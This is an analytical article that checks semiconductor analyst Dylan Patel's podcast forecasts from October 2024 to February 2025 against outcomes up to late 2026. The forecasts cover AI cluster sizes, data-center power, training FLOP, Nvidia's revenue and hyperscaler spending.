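# Dylan Patel's podcast estimates of AI compute and China's chips, October 2024 to February 2025, and how they held up

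## Who Dylan Patel is, how SemiAnalysis makes its estimates, and who was listening

Dylan Patel is an American semiconductor analyst and the founder of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on chips and data centers. In three long podcast interviews between October 2024 and February 2025, he estimated how many chips AI companies' largest systems would hold, how much power and money these systems would take, and how far US trade restrictions were holding China back. AI companies mostly keep such information private, but forecasters want it because computing power, or compute, is one of the main inputs to AI progress. Most compute comes from GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel, and Nvidia dominates the GPU market. A cluster is a group of GPUs networked closely enough to train one model together, on one site or several.

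### From hardware forums to a research firm

Patel grew up in rural Georgia. When his Xbox 360 broke, he found a repair on a hardware forum that involved shorting the temperature sensor, and he stayed on to argue about electronics. He later moderated Reddit communities, started reading chip companies' earnings reports at 18, and invested his internship money in their shares. In his first job, he simulated hurricanes, earthquakes and wildfires for a financial company.

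Patel told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he "quiet quit" in 2020, toured the national parks in a truck and began a newsletter, while people who had read his posts paid him small sums for advice. Late in 2021 he put an article about photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that chipmakers put on silicon wafers, behind a paywall. The next day he had 40 paying subscribers. He began hiring in 2022. He gave slightly different dates in an earlier interview, Latent Space's *The State of Silicon and the GPU Poors*, where he said he had consulted since 2017 and blogged since November 2021. The discrepancy is unimportant, but it illustrates his habit of talking fast, from memory and in round figures.

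By October 2024 SemiAnalysis had 14 people across the US, Japan, Taiwan, Singapore and France. Some had come from chip equipment makers, others from Microsoft or hedge funds. The firm has grown a great deal since, and in November 2026 it advertised 44 open roles and said it had more than 318,000 newsletter subscribers.

### Counting parts and watching buildings

SemiAnalysis makes its estimates by tracking both parts and buildings. Google, for example, designs its own AI chips, called TPUs. It does not publish how many it makes, and Patel told Latent Space that most people at its AI lab don't know either. But Celestica assembles the machines and other companies supply design work and testing, so Patel estimates the number of chips from what Google has ordered from them. SemiAnalysis also follows makers of servers, cables and chipmaking tools to estimate how many chips of each kind leave the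 factories every quarter and who gets them.

At the other end are the data centers. In 2024 SemiAnalysis was tracking over 4,000 of them through property records, power use, satellite images and freedom-of-information requests. By late 2026 the product, called the *Datacenter Industry Model*, covered more than 6,000. Land deals and permits are the first evidence of construction. Satellite images then show the grading and steel, the size of the generator yard and cooling plant indicates the design capacity, and utility filings show when the power comes on.

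Each type of chip needs a certain amount of power, so SemiAnalysis can calculate how many megawatts a company's chip purchases require and compare that with the megawatts available in the company's buildings. If the chips need more than the buildings can supply, either an estimate is wrong or the company is about to run short of power.

Patel also draws on company accounts and what he learns at some 40 technical conferences a year, and he infers companies' intentions from their spending. In BG2's *AI Semiconductor Landscape feat. Dylan Patel*, he argued that Microsoft would hardly spend billions of dollars on fiber to connect its data centers if it thought scaling was over. The spending is good evidence that Microsoft expects scaling to continue, but much weaker evidence that it will.

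Outsiders can rarely check the result. SemiAnalysis sells the model to institutions as an Excel workbook, separately from the newsletter. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* contrasts this with the practice of Epoch AI, a research group that publishes its estimates for the largest AI data centers online. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the group estimates a building's power capacity from the cooling units and fans in satellite images.

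Some uncertainty would remain even with access to the workbook. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images are a poor guide to the number and type of chips inside a building, or to the power they draw. The Federation replies that analysts can still use images to verify construction and broadly estimate capacity. Both points seem partly right, and together they suggest that Patel's numbers should be fairly reliable on sites and power, less reliable on the chips inside, and least reliable on what a company is training there.

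Podcast listeners also can't tell whether Patel took a figure from the workbook, heard it at a conference or came up with it on the spot. In a passage that The Chip Letter's *Dylan and Jon on the Dwarkesh Podcast* picked out, Patel himself said that "no one knows what's going on" because people at each layer of the chip industry understand only the layers next to their own.

### Customers who are also subjects

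The companies Patel makes estimates about also pay him. By October 2024 his customers included almost every hyperscaler (the largest cloud and internet companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta), along with many chip companies and investors. Patel treats the fact that hyperscalers buy his data and like it as validation. It does give the estimates some support, since Microsoft knows how many chips it has and would notice a bad estimate of that number. But Microsoft presumably buys the data to learn about Amazon, and it can't check Amazon's numbers the same way.

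About ten minutes into the Dwarkesh recording, Patel left to take a call from "Colette", presumably Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief. The host joked that Nvidia was updating him on its earnings, and Patel answered that it wasn't exactly that. When he returned, he described the call as "just color" about margins and about Hopper and Blackwell, two generations of Nvidia chips. Nvidia was the most important single subject of his research. On BG2 that December, he put its share of the world's AI workloads at over 98% without Google and about 70% with it.

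Investors are close to him too. Brad Gerstner, one of BG2's two hosts, said on air that the team at Altimeter, his investment firm, talks with Patel's team "all the time". The ties have since grown closer. Long Yue (2026), in a Chinese-language report on a later podcast, wrote that companies including Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI had donated more than $50 million worth of hardware to a SemiAnalysis chip benchmark.

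None of this makes his estimates wrong, and such access probably helps him get some of them right. But it suggests that his errors would lean toward the industry's expectations, because someone who hears mostly from people who build, supply and finance data centers will tend to take their plans seriously and hear less from people who expect the money to run out. SemiAnalysis says it dates each site from evidence on the ground and explains where its dates differ from the operator's announcements. That gives its data on individual sites some protection against this bias, but does little for a quick spoken answer about 2028.

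### The three interviews

The Dwarkesh Podcast published the first interview, which runs a little over two hours, on 2 October 2024. The trading firm Jane Street sponsored the episode to recruit machine learning researchers, which suggests that some of them listen. The host, Dwarkesh Patel (no relation), interviews AI researchers and people around them. His first question was what Xi Jinping would do if he were "scaling-pilled", meaning convinced that more compute reliably gives better AI.

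The other guest was Jon Y, who does not give his surname and runs Asianometry, a YouTube channel on semiconductors and business history. He pushed back mainly on money. When Patel said that revenue doesn't matter, Jon Y said that it does, and that the spending could not last without money coming in. He also pointed out that the whole argument assumed that GPT-5, OpenAI's next major model, would be good. He challenged Patel less on chip counts, and said he felt like a fraud sitting in front of him, especially once the talk turned to tens of thousands of wafers.

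The BG2 interview followed on 23 December 2024 and lasted well over an hour, with Patel as the only guest. Gerstner and his co-host Bill Gurley are investors, and their audience is largely investors too. They wanted to know whether the build-out would continue through 2025 and 2026, with trillions of dollars of market value at stake. OpenAI's model o1 appears as "0.1" in the unofficial transcript, so its figures are worth checking against the recording.

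Lex Fridman published the third podcast, which lasts about five hours, on 3 February 2025, two weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for DeepSeek, China, OpenAI, NVIDIA, xAI, TSMC, Stargate, and AI Megaclusters* opens with Fridman's promise to keep the conversation accessible to people outside AI. This podcast probably had the widest audience of the three. The other guest was Nathan Lambert, a research scientist at the Allen Institute for AI who writes the blog Interconnects. Lambert explained how DeepSeek had trained its models, and Patel covered much of the hardware side, including the export controls, the US rules that limit which chips and chipmaking tools companies may sell to China. Lambert pressed him on how far smuggling could scale as a way around the controls.

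### How far the numbers traveled

SemiAnalysis's written work had reached AI researchers well before these interviews. A 2023 article on Google's chips gave the field the terms "GPU-rich" and "GPU-poor", and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, publicly complained about it. The *'AI hardware' directory* on the writer Gwern Branwen's website lists a 2025 report by Patel and colleagues on AI in the Middle East next to pieces by Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Nesov, two bloggers whom forecasters read. Nesov, who estimates AI companies' compute on the forum LessWrong, has linked to the firm's articles, and at least one reader in his thread there took up the argument from the article itself. Policy people could also hear Patel on ChinaTalk, a podcast that the Lawfare Institute helps to publish, where Schneider brought him and Jon Y together again for *SemiAnalysis on Top Chip Stories of 2024*.

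There is little evidence that the three podcasts themselves influenced other people's work. An obvious place to look is AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research within about three years. Its numbers on chips and training runs came from Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025). Dean used Epoch AI for who owned how many chips, the market researcher Omdia for spending on servers, and the *New York Times* for OpenAI's costs. Dean also mentions a cluster of 400,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips for Anthropic. SemiAnalysis sells this kind of count, but Dean does not give a source for it in the text.

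Patel and Dean can be compared directly on one figure, the cost of training GPT-4. Patel told the Dwarkesh Podcast it was about $500 million, while Dean uses about $100 million. Part of the gap depends on which expenses are counted. Patel had explained to Latent Space that using 20,000 chips for three months at a dollar per chip per hour costs far less than $500 million (it comes to about $43 million), and that data and other expenses make up the rest.

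The clearest case of a spoken figure entering a forecast dates from 2026. In a later interview with the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel said that Anthropic needed well above five gigawatts of data center capacity by the end of the year. Nesov took figures from that interview and separated the compute Anthropic rents for itself from the compute cloud companies use to serve its models. With some interpolation, Nesov arrived at three to four gigawatts as an input for estimating future training runs. Epoch AI cites "third parties" who expect five to six gigawatts each for Anthropic and OpenAI. Patel gave much the same range, but Epoch AI does not name its sources there.

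The influence of the 2024 and 2025 interviews is plausible but mostly undocumented. Patel tends to say on air what his firm has also published, so a forecaster who repeats one of the firm's estimates of cluster size may have heard it or read it.

### From chips to training FLOP

A claim about a cluster becomes comparable with a claim about a model only after a conversion. The common unit is FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the sum is simple:

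training FLOP = chips × operations per second × share of time used well × seconds

The Nvidia H100, the standard chip in 2023 and 2024, does at most about 1e15 (10 to the power 15) operations, or FLOP, per second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other, so a large training run gets perhaps 40% of that maximum, a share called utilization. At that rate, 100,000 H100s running for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, do about 3.5e26 FLOP. Dean's figure for the same number of chips over four months is about 3e26, which fits a utilization of 30%. Assuming 40% instead of 30% raises an estimate by a third. Assuming 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raises it more, because the switch roughly doubles an H100's speed.

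Because not all chips are H100s, forecasters convert other chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would do the same work. Dean put all of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2024 at about 360,000 H100-equivalents. That total included the cluster of 400,000 Trainium2 chips, each of which counts as less than one H100. Power use gives another rough check on chip counts. Dean's figure for 2023 is 1.3 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, including cooling and everything else, so a gigawatt site, which draws as much power as a large power plant produces, would hold around 770,000 of them.

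Patel objected on the Dwarkesh Podcast to the usual way of counting compute, which multiplies a model's active parameters by the amount of training text and then by six. This covers pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out later training stages, the compute used to generate synthetic data, and inference, which is running a finished model to answer requests. Counting from the chips avoids some of these omissions, but it requires knowing what the chips were doing, which usually only the company knows.

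By December 2026 each of Patel's claims falls under one of five verdicts:

- Held: the outcome came close to what he said, in size and in date.
- Partly held: he had the direction or one part of the claim right, and clearly missed on the rest.
- Failed: events went against the claim.
- Not yet due: the date he gave is still ahead.
- Cannot be checked: the facts are not public, or the claim was too vague to test.

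Patel often said that something was possible or that he thought it would happen, and a claim that something is possible is harder to refute than a prediction. He called his largest number, a total of 1e30 FLOP for a single model in 2028 or 2029, "very possible". The clusters that were supposed to lead up to that model are already due, though the model itself is not.

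## How large AI clusters would become

Patel expected the largest cluster to grow about tenfold in a year and then continue growing at roughly that pace. In October 2024 he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the largest so far had 100,000 GPUs. He expected one with 300,000 to 500,000 of Nvidia's next-generation GPUs by the end of 2025. Each would be two to three times as fast as an H100, so the cluster would match about a million H100s. He expected a single site to draw a gigawatt in 2026, and the five regions he believed Microsoft was linking by fiber to draw at least two to three gigawatts together. He reached his figure of 1e30 FLOP for 2028 or 2029 by extending this growth.

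On the Lex Fridman Podcast in February 2025, Patel said Elon Musk's xAI had 200,000 GPUs in Memphis, Meta had 128,000, and OpenAI had 100,000 in Arizona. He said Amazon was building a cluster of 400,000 of its own Trainium2 chips for Anthropic. He expected clusters to reach 500,000 to 700,000 GPUs by 2026, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, to draw 2.2 gigawatts at full scale. He also expected data centers to use 10% of US electricity by 2028 to 2030.

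A company can announce a gigawatt site years before the site can draw that much power, and a site that does draw a gigawatt may serve several customers at once. Epoch AI's data are the best public check on these forecasts, but they mostly cover a site's power and computing capacity on a given date and rarely show what anyone trained there.

### From chips to watts

An H100 draws 700 watts. Patel estimated 1,200 to 1,400 watts per GPU after including the processors, memory and networking around it, so 100,000 H100s would need 140 megawatts at the upper figure. He put the 20,000 older GPUs that trained GPT-4 at 15 to 20 megawatts. He applied the per-GPU range a little loosely. He estimated 150 megawatts for Meta's 128,000 GPUs, which is about 1,200 watts each, but at 1,400 watts they would need 179 megawatts.

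For the next generation, which Nvidia sells in a system called the GB200, he allowed 2,000 watts per GPU with everything included. At that rate, 500,000 GPUs draw a gigawatt.

Patel's second figure is almost exactly right for the computers at Abilene but too low for the site as a whole. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, each of the eight buildings has room for about 50,000 GB200s and 103 megawatts of IT power, which excludes cooling. That is 2,060 watts per GPU. But Crusoe (2025), the company building the campus, gives its total capacity as 1.2 gigawatts, or 3,000 watts for each of 400,000 GPUs. Half a million GB200s need about a gigawatt of IT power, plus perhaps 200 to 500 megawatts for cooling, losses and spare capacity.

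### The clusters of 2024 and 2025

Patel's figure of 100,000 GPUs for 2024 was correct but hardly a forecast. According to Epoch AI, xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis reached that size on 2 September, a month before the interview. His February count of 200,000 for xAI also held up. Epoch AI found that xAI reached that number two weeks after the podcast.

The counts for Meta and OpenAI cannot be checked. Epoch AI puts Microsoft's site in Goodyear, Arizona, at only 58,000 H100-equivalents in January 2025, but Microsoft may have had other chips nearby. Epoch AI lists no Meta cluster of the size Patel described for early 2025, but it concentrates on facilities that opened in 2024 or later and may have omitted an older one.

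Amazon surpassed the forecast of 400,000 Trainium2 chips, announcing in October 2025 that nearly half a million were in use. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* places about that many at one Indiana site, with computing power equivalent to roughly 300,000 H100s.

His main forecast for 2025 did less well. At the end of December the largest single site, New Carlisle, had about 470,000 H100-equivalents, half of what he had forecast. He had allowed for several sites, and he came closer if they are counted together. The sites that Epoch AI links to OpenAI (Goodyear, Abilene, a Microsoft site near Atlanta and Project Osmium) add up to roughly a million. However, Microsoft probably used part of that capacity itself, Oracle owned the chips in Abilene, and there is no public evidence that the four ever worked as one cluster. The first single site to pass a million was xAI's Colossus 2, in about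 June 2026. The forecast partly held, since the size was right but the date was about six months early.

The six-month miss came from a large error in the growth rate. Patel had assumed that the size of the largest site would double every ten months. It doubled about every seven, growing from 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 to nearly 1.5 million in November 2026, or by a factor of 3.3 a year.

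### Gigawatt sites in 2026

In late November 2026 these were the five largest sites by computing power, as estimated by Epoch AI:

| Site | IT power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents | Owner of the chips | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 | 1,019,000 | Oracle | OpenAI |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 | 818,000 | Amazon | Anthropic |
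| Prometheus | 676 | 770,000 | Meta | Meta |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 636 | 769,000 | Microsoft | probably OpenAI and Microsoft |

The forecast of a gigawatt site in 2026 held. Two sites exceed a gigawatt on IT power alone, and Abilene does when cooling is included. Epoch AI says in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* that its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. The forecast would have failed only if the estimates for all three sites were much too high.

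The forecast of clusters of 500,000 to 700,000 GPUs held, but only just. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* draws on a SpaceX stock-market filing that lists two groups of 110,000 GPUs and an expansion of at least 220,000 more. Epoch AI thinks all 440,000 were in place by mid-June. If the chips added since then are similar, the November estimate implies about 580,000. This result depends on a recent revision, since early in November Epoch AI still had the site at its June size. Three companies use Colossus 2, so it is also doubtful that anyone has trained a single model on all of it.

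Patel said that OpenAI had announced 2.2 gigawatts for Abilene and that the site wasn't built. Six weeks later, Crusoe's plan was for eight buildings and 1.2 gigawatts by mid-2026. The first building was running by September 2025 and the second by December. On 10 September 2026, Oracle said it had delivered six of the eight. Epoch AI estimates that the last two will be ready around 1 November, based on the pace of earlier construction.

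Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to expand the site to 2.1 gigawatts but dropped the idea, preferring to put the capacity at other locations. In March 2026 Crusoe (2026) announced a 900-megawatt campus next door for Microsoft, which would bring the whole complex to 2.1 gigawatts. Patel's claim partly held. He may turn out nearly right about how much power goes to the Texas complex, but he had described it as one connected cluster for training, and OpenAI will have little more than half of the capacity.

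### Training one model on several sites

Patel's larger estimates depended on companies learning to train one model across distant sites. Each GPU works on its own slice of the data, shares the result with all the others, and then waits until they have all updated the model, so one slow connection can leave the whole cluster idle. He believed Microsoft and OpenAI had solved this problem, mainly because of Microsoft's fiber deals, which he put at more than $10 billion.

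Patel was right about what Microsoft intended. *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, Microsoft's November 2025 announcement of its Fairwater network, describes data centers in different states working together on a single training job. Microsoft had laid or repurposed 120,000 miles of fiber for this. The Wisconsin and Atlanta sites are about 700 miles apart. A signal crosses that distance in around six milliseconds, so the volume of data is probably a bigger difficulty than the delay.

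Microsoft made the announcement before it had much to connect. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* dates the start of operations there to April 2026. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, said in the same announcement that nobody had really run into the problem of training across regions yet, because nobody else had reached Microsoft's scale. Microsoft didn't say how much the distance reduces efficiency. When the Dwarkesh Podcast's host asked Patel whether the loss might be 20% or 50%, he replied that "you need the secrets" to know.

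Patel's estimate of two to three gigawatts for the linked regions partly held up. By June 2026, Atlanta had 636 megawatts of IT power and Wisconsin had 369, together about a gigawatt, or 1.2 to 1.4 with cooling. Adding Abilene would bring the total above two. Patel counted a Texas site by Oracle and Crusoe among those being built for Microsoft and OpenAI, but no public evidence shows that it is on Microsoft's network. Microsoft as a whole passed two gigawatts early, since Tom's Hardware (2025) quotes the company as saying it had added more than that in a single year. Most of that capacity probably went to ordinary cloud services and to running models.

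Company statements do little to settle such questions. Microsoft declared the Wisconsin site "fully operational" in June 2026, according to w.media's *Microsoft’s US$ 3.3 billion Wisconsin data center goes live ahead of schedule* (2026). Satellite images from a month earlier showed that the shell of the second building was unfinished, and Epoch AI expects the building to open in early 2027.

Other companies also spread their chips across several sites. Albergotti (2025) reported in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* that Project Rainier, Amazon's cluster for Anthropic, covers three states. Patel said in February 2025 that Google had the largest cluster "by a significant margin", counting its neighboring sites in Iowa and Nebraska together. Epoch AI's figures for three such sites in that period add up to about 180,000 H100-equivalents, slightly fewer than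 Colossus 1. Those figures may leave out Google's older buildings, so Patel's claim cannot be checked.

### Power as the bottleneck

Patel thought the price of electricity hardly mattered. He said that servers make up roughly 80% of the cost of an H100 cluster over its life, the building 10% and power 10%. Doubling the price of power would therefore raise the total by about 10%. Switching the chips off for eight hours a day to wait for cheap solar power would raise the cost of each working hour by about 45%, because the servers and the building cost the same whether or not they are in use. AI companies will therefore pay a high price for uninterrupted power that is available now.

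Getting power to the site was the hard part. American electricity demand had been flat for years, so the makers of transformers and substations had shrunk. If customers suddenly wanted three times as much equipment, Patel said, these manufacturers might supply 50% more in the first year. Training also strains the power supply because consumption drops whenever the GPUs pause to exchange results, then jumps when they resume. To keep the load steady, Meta wrote a setting that makes idle GPUs compute meaningless numbers, and Musk bought batteries.

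Chips looked plentiful by comparison, since Nvidia had made nearly six million of the H100's generation in two years and the largest cluster used 100,000. Patel expected data centers to be a tighter limit than chips in 2025 and 2026, and chip factories to become a constraint in 2026 or 2027. But he also named high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging as limits, and warned that each time the industry removed one bottleneck, it would reach another after growing 10% or 20% more.

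Builders' actions in 2025 support Patel's view. xAI put gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get approval sooner, and had 110,000 GB200s running at Colossus 2 less than eight months after it began clearing land. At least three of the seven US sites in OpenAI's Stargate project will have their own gas plants, so they won't have to wait for a grid connection. Microsoft said it put the two Fairwater sites so far apart because of land and power. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on the BG2 podcast late that year that he had chips in inventory he couldn't plug in because he lacked buildings with power.

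The same evidence suggests that power limited companies less than it seemed to, since a company willing to burn gas on site could get around much of the shortage. Memory became scarce, and its price rose steeply from late 2025 into 2026. Patel was right that data centers were a tighter limit than chips and their memory in 2025, but it is much less clear that this was still true in 2026, so his claim partly held.

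He was less reliable on how much electricity data centers already used. In October 2024 he estimated their share of US consumption at 4% to 5%, but four months later he said 2% to 3%. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which studies this for the US Department of Energy, estimated 4.4% for 2023, so his first estimate was more accurate. The laboratory projected 6.7% to 12% for 2028. Patel's 10% forecast is within that range, but its date has not yet arrived.

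### A model trained with 1e30 FLOP

When Patel mentioned 1e30 FLOP, the host called it six orders of magnitude, or 100,000 times, more than GPT-4, and Patel agreed. A factor of 100,000 is five orders of magnitude, not six, and both figures are too high. GPT-4 took an estimated 2e25 FLOP, so 1e30 is 50,000 times as much.

A million H100-equivalents running for 100 days at 40% utilization perform about 3.5e27 FLOP. Patel's model needs 1e30, nearly 300 times as much. Starting from the million H100-equivalents that Patel expected at the end of 2025, compute would have to grow almost sevenfold a year to reach that by the end of 2028, or fourfold a year to reach it by the end of 2029. The largest site's compute has grown 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. If that continues, the largest site at the end of 2029 will perform about 2e29 FLOP in 100 days, a fifth of what the model needs.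 Current construction plans are below even that trend. The largest site that Epoch AI expects in 2028, Fairwater Wisconsin, would have 4.5 million H100-equivalents, enough for about 1.6e28 FLOP in 100 days.

The training runs on record are smaller still. The website *Power & grid demand* reproduces Epoch AI's estimates, the largest of which is about 5e26 for xAI's Grok 4, or 25 times GPT-4. The list has no figure for the GPT-6 models or for any of Anthropic's, so the true record is probably higher. Patel had named Microsoft's Arizona site as the place where OpenAI would train GPT-5. The list puts GPT-5 at only about 6e25, which 100,000 H100s could compute in under three weeks, so a large cluster evidently doesn't have to mean a large training run.

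Patel meant 1e30 as the total for all stages of training and some inference, which makes his claim more plausible than if he had meant pre-training alone. The work after pre-training can go on for a year and doesn't all have to happen in one place. But including it makes the claim harder to test, because companies seldom publish such totals.

The forecast is not yet due, but even on this generous reading, 1e30 FLOP looks unlikely by the end of 2029 on present plans. Epoch AI expects all seven US Stargate sites to have the equivalent of 20 million H100s in total when they are finished around the end of 2028, which is as much AI compute as the whole world had at the end of 2025. If OpenAI used all of it on one model for a full year at 40% utilization, the total would be 2.5e29 FLOP, or about 5e29 with 8-bit numbers.

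## Whether demand and money would keep up

In late 2024 many investors doubted that AI companies needed clusters this large. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had just called data the fossil fuel of AI, because there is only one internet and models had already learned from most of it. If larger pre-training runs no longer produced much better models, Nvidia's customers might have little reason to buy ten times as many chips. The hosts of BG2 raised this concern with Patel that December.

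### Why companies kept building

Patel agreed that pre-training was getting harder to justify. Each comparable improvement costs about ten times as much as the last. A company can increase its spending from $30 million to $300 million and then to $3 billion, but raising $30 billion for the next step is difficult. Each step also needs more training text, because a model improves less if only its size increases.

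But he thought companies had found another way to use compute in training, by having models generate their own data. A company gives a model a problem with a checkable answer, such as code that has to pass a test. The model makes hundreds of attempts, software discards the failures, and the company trains the model on the few that succeed. This works for programming, mathematics and much of engineering, but works badly where success is a matter of taste, as with a painting or a tactful email.

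Most of the compute goes into the attempts. By Patel's figures, learning from a piece of text takes about three times as much compute as generating it, so if a model makes 100 attempts of equal length and learns from two, the attempts use 94% of the total. The attempts can also run in a different data center from the rest of the training, which fits Microsoft's plan to link its sites.

Patel said companies had so far spent perhaps tens of millions of dollars on training models to reason, so they could increase that spending enormously with chips they already had. He expected the next year's gains to come faster as a result. He was right that reasoning would be the source of those gains. OpenAI released Orion, its much-delayed large model, as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 to a muted reception, while training in reasoning brought rapid progress in programming and mathematics.

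### Why reasoning models need more chips

Reasoning also makes each answer more expensive. In Patel's example, an ordinary model answers a request for code with 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words). OpenAI's o1 gives an answer of the same length after 10,000 tokens of reasoning, so it generates 11 times as many tokens.

Each token also costs more, because the server has to keep a record of the whole conversation in memory, and longer conversations leave room for fewer users. A $300,000 server that could handle 256 users at once with an ordinary model could handle only a quarter or a fifth as many with a reasoning model. Multiplying 11 by four or five gives 44 to 55, which Patel rounded to 50.

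That sum is right, but he got two details wrong. He said the record in memory grows with the square of the conversation's length. In a standard model, the record grows in proportion to the length, while the amount of calculation grows with the square. He also said customers paid ten times as much per token for ten times as many tokens, and that this made a query 50 times as expensive, but the correct figure would be 100 times.

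Patel thought the industry hadn't overbuilt, but his view depended on customers wanting the expensive models. He calculated that one quarter's worth of Nvidia chips, running only the small model Llama 7B, could give everyone on Earth 100 tokens per second. If the chips were used only that way, he said, the industry had already overbuilt absurdly. But he thought a model that makes a programmer paid $300,000 a year 20% more productive is worth $60,000 a year, far more than the queries cost.

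The claim that reasoning would raise demand for inference held. In 2026 Patel told the Dwarkesh Podcast that Anthropic needed another $40 billion of compute just to support its growing revenue. At about $10 billion a year to rent a gigawatt, that is four gigawatts, before any increase for research. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, made the same connection in February 2026 when he said that "compute is revenues", as Fortune (2026) reported, though he had a commercial interest in saying so because Nvidia sells the compute.

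### Nvidia and its rivals

Patel thought Nvidia led because it was good at software, hardware and networking, while its competitors each lacked at least one of them. The software mattered most in training, where researchers constantly try new things and have no time to tune each experiment for an unfamiliar chip. Inference was easier to move to other chips. Microsoft, for example, ran only five or six models, each for about six months, and earned about $10 billion a year from them, so it could afford engineers to adapt them to AMD's chips. Patel said rivals would take Nvidia's business if it stopped improving.

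His forecast for Nvidia's revenue, given on the Lex Fridman Podcast in February 2025, was one of his best:

| Nvidia's financial year | Patel's figure | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| To January 2025 | "a hundred something billion" | $130.5 billion |
| To January 2026 | "200 something billion" | $215.9 billion |
| To January 2027 | could nearly double, or more | about $424 billion, including a forecast for the last quarter |

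The first two results come from Nvidia (2025) and Nvidia (2026). The third is the sum of about $81.5 billion for February to April, the $96.2 billion that Nvidia reported for May to July, $115.8 billion for August to October and the company's forecast of $130 billion for the final quarter. That quarter has an extra week, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing, but revenue would still grow about 1.9-fold without it. Patel's forecast held, and he had based it on the data centers his firm could see being built.

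Patel was wrong about Google's TPU rentals. He admired the TPUs as complete systems, but said that Google rented few of them to outsiders and that Apple accounted for over 70% of the rental revenue. Google kept much of the software to itself, its list prices put customers off, and it could earn more by using the chips for its own products. Asked if this would change, he said "I don't see any reason why it would". Ten months later, Anthropic announced that it would use up to a million TPUs in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars.

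Patel said that AMD designed excellent chips but had "no clue" about software, and that its share of AI chip revenue would fall in 2025. AMD's whole data center business grew by about a third that year, roughly half Nvidia's growth rate, so the forecast held. He had given listeners no reason to expect the contract AMD won in October 2025 to supply OpenAI with six gigawatts of GPUs. But deliveries were to start only in the second half of 2026, and AMD offered OpenAI the right to acquire up to about a tenth of its shares almost for free. AMD would probably not have needed to offer that if its chips had been as attractive as Nvidia's.

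### Spending before revenue

Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2024 that revenue didn't matter, meaning that it didn't have to arrive yet. Microsoft paid for a cluster in 2023 and early 2024, OpenAI trained a model on it in mid-2024 and released it late that year, and customers would pay for it in 2025 and 2026. Revenue in those two years therefore had to justify only the roughly $10 billion spent in 2023, and investors would decide on the next, much larger sum before that revenue came in. This argument postpones but doesn't solve the problem the host raised, that if each model costs 100 times as much as the last, revenue has to grow just as fast.

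Patel thought executives would accept the delay because they feared falling behind. He compared their reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the safer bet because being wrong does so little harm. As he described it, building too much would annoy a company's shareholders, but building too little could lose it the whole business. He first attributed the line that under-investing is the greater risk to Microsoft's Satya Nadella, "word for word", and then correctly to Google's Sundar Pichai, who had said it on an earnings call that July.

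Companies could also hedge by putting up buildings for 2027 and deciding later whether to fill them with chips, which make up most of a cluster's cost. On BG2, Patel put the cost of overspending at $20 billion to $50 billion. One of the hosts replied that spending for this reason makes companies more likely to overshoot, as they have in every bubble.

The hyperscalers kept spending, and Patel was right that Wall Street had underestimated how much. He said on BG2 that its estimates of their capital spending were "all far too low", a phrase that also appears in a listener's notes, *Long form Interview with Dylan Patel*. Two months later Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced plans to spend about $75 billion in 2025, when analysts had expected about $58 billion. It ended up spending $91 billion.

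He predicted a "reckoning" in 2026, when spending would continue if models kept getting better and there would be a shake-out if they didn't. The models improved, and spending rose again. According to newsmode's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis on the $200B AI CapEx, Chip Wars*, Patel put that year's spending at $200 billion for Amazon and $180 billion for Google. In August 2026, Nvidia forecast 70% revenue growth for its next financial year, when analysts had expected 44% (Gerut, 2026, *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*). Patel's prediction held, but because it was conditional, it could have failed only if models had improved while budgets fell, or stalled while budgets rose.

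Patel's boldest claim about money was that OpenAI couldn't pay for the clusters planned for 2025 without raising $50 billion to $100 billion, and that it would do so by early that year. On the day the episode came out, OpenAI announced that it had raised $6.6 billion. It announced a $40 billion round on 31 March 2025, with most of the money to follow later in the year, and another of $110 billion in February 2026. The claim partly held. Patel's figure was too high for early 2025, but much closer than an extrapolation from $6.6 billion would have been. He was wrong that the clusters depended on that fundraising, because Oracle and Microsoft bought the chips and OpenAI only had to promise to rent them.

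### GPT-5 as the test

Jon Y accepted that revenue could lag behind spending, but said the whole argument was void if GPT-5 didn't "blow people's socks off". Patel had "tremendous belief" in GPT-5 and expected it to impress people so much that they would give OpenAI the money. He also joked that a misleading demo would be enough.

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Many users thought it was only a modest improvement, and so many missed the older GPT-4o that OpenAI brought it back for paying customers within days. Fortune (2025) reported that by late September, Sam Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg were acknowledging that warnings of an AI bubble might have some truth.

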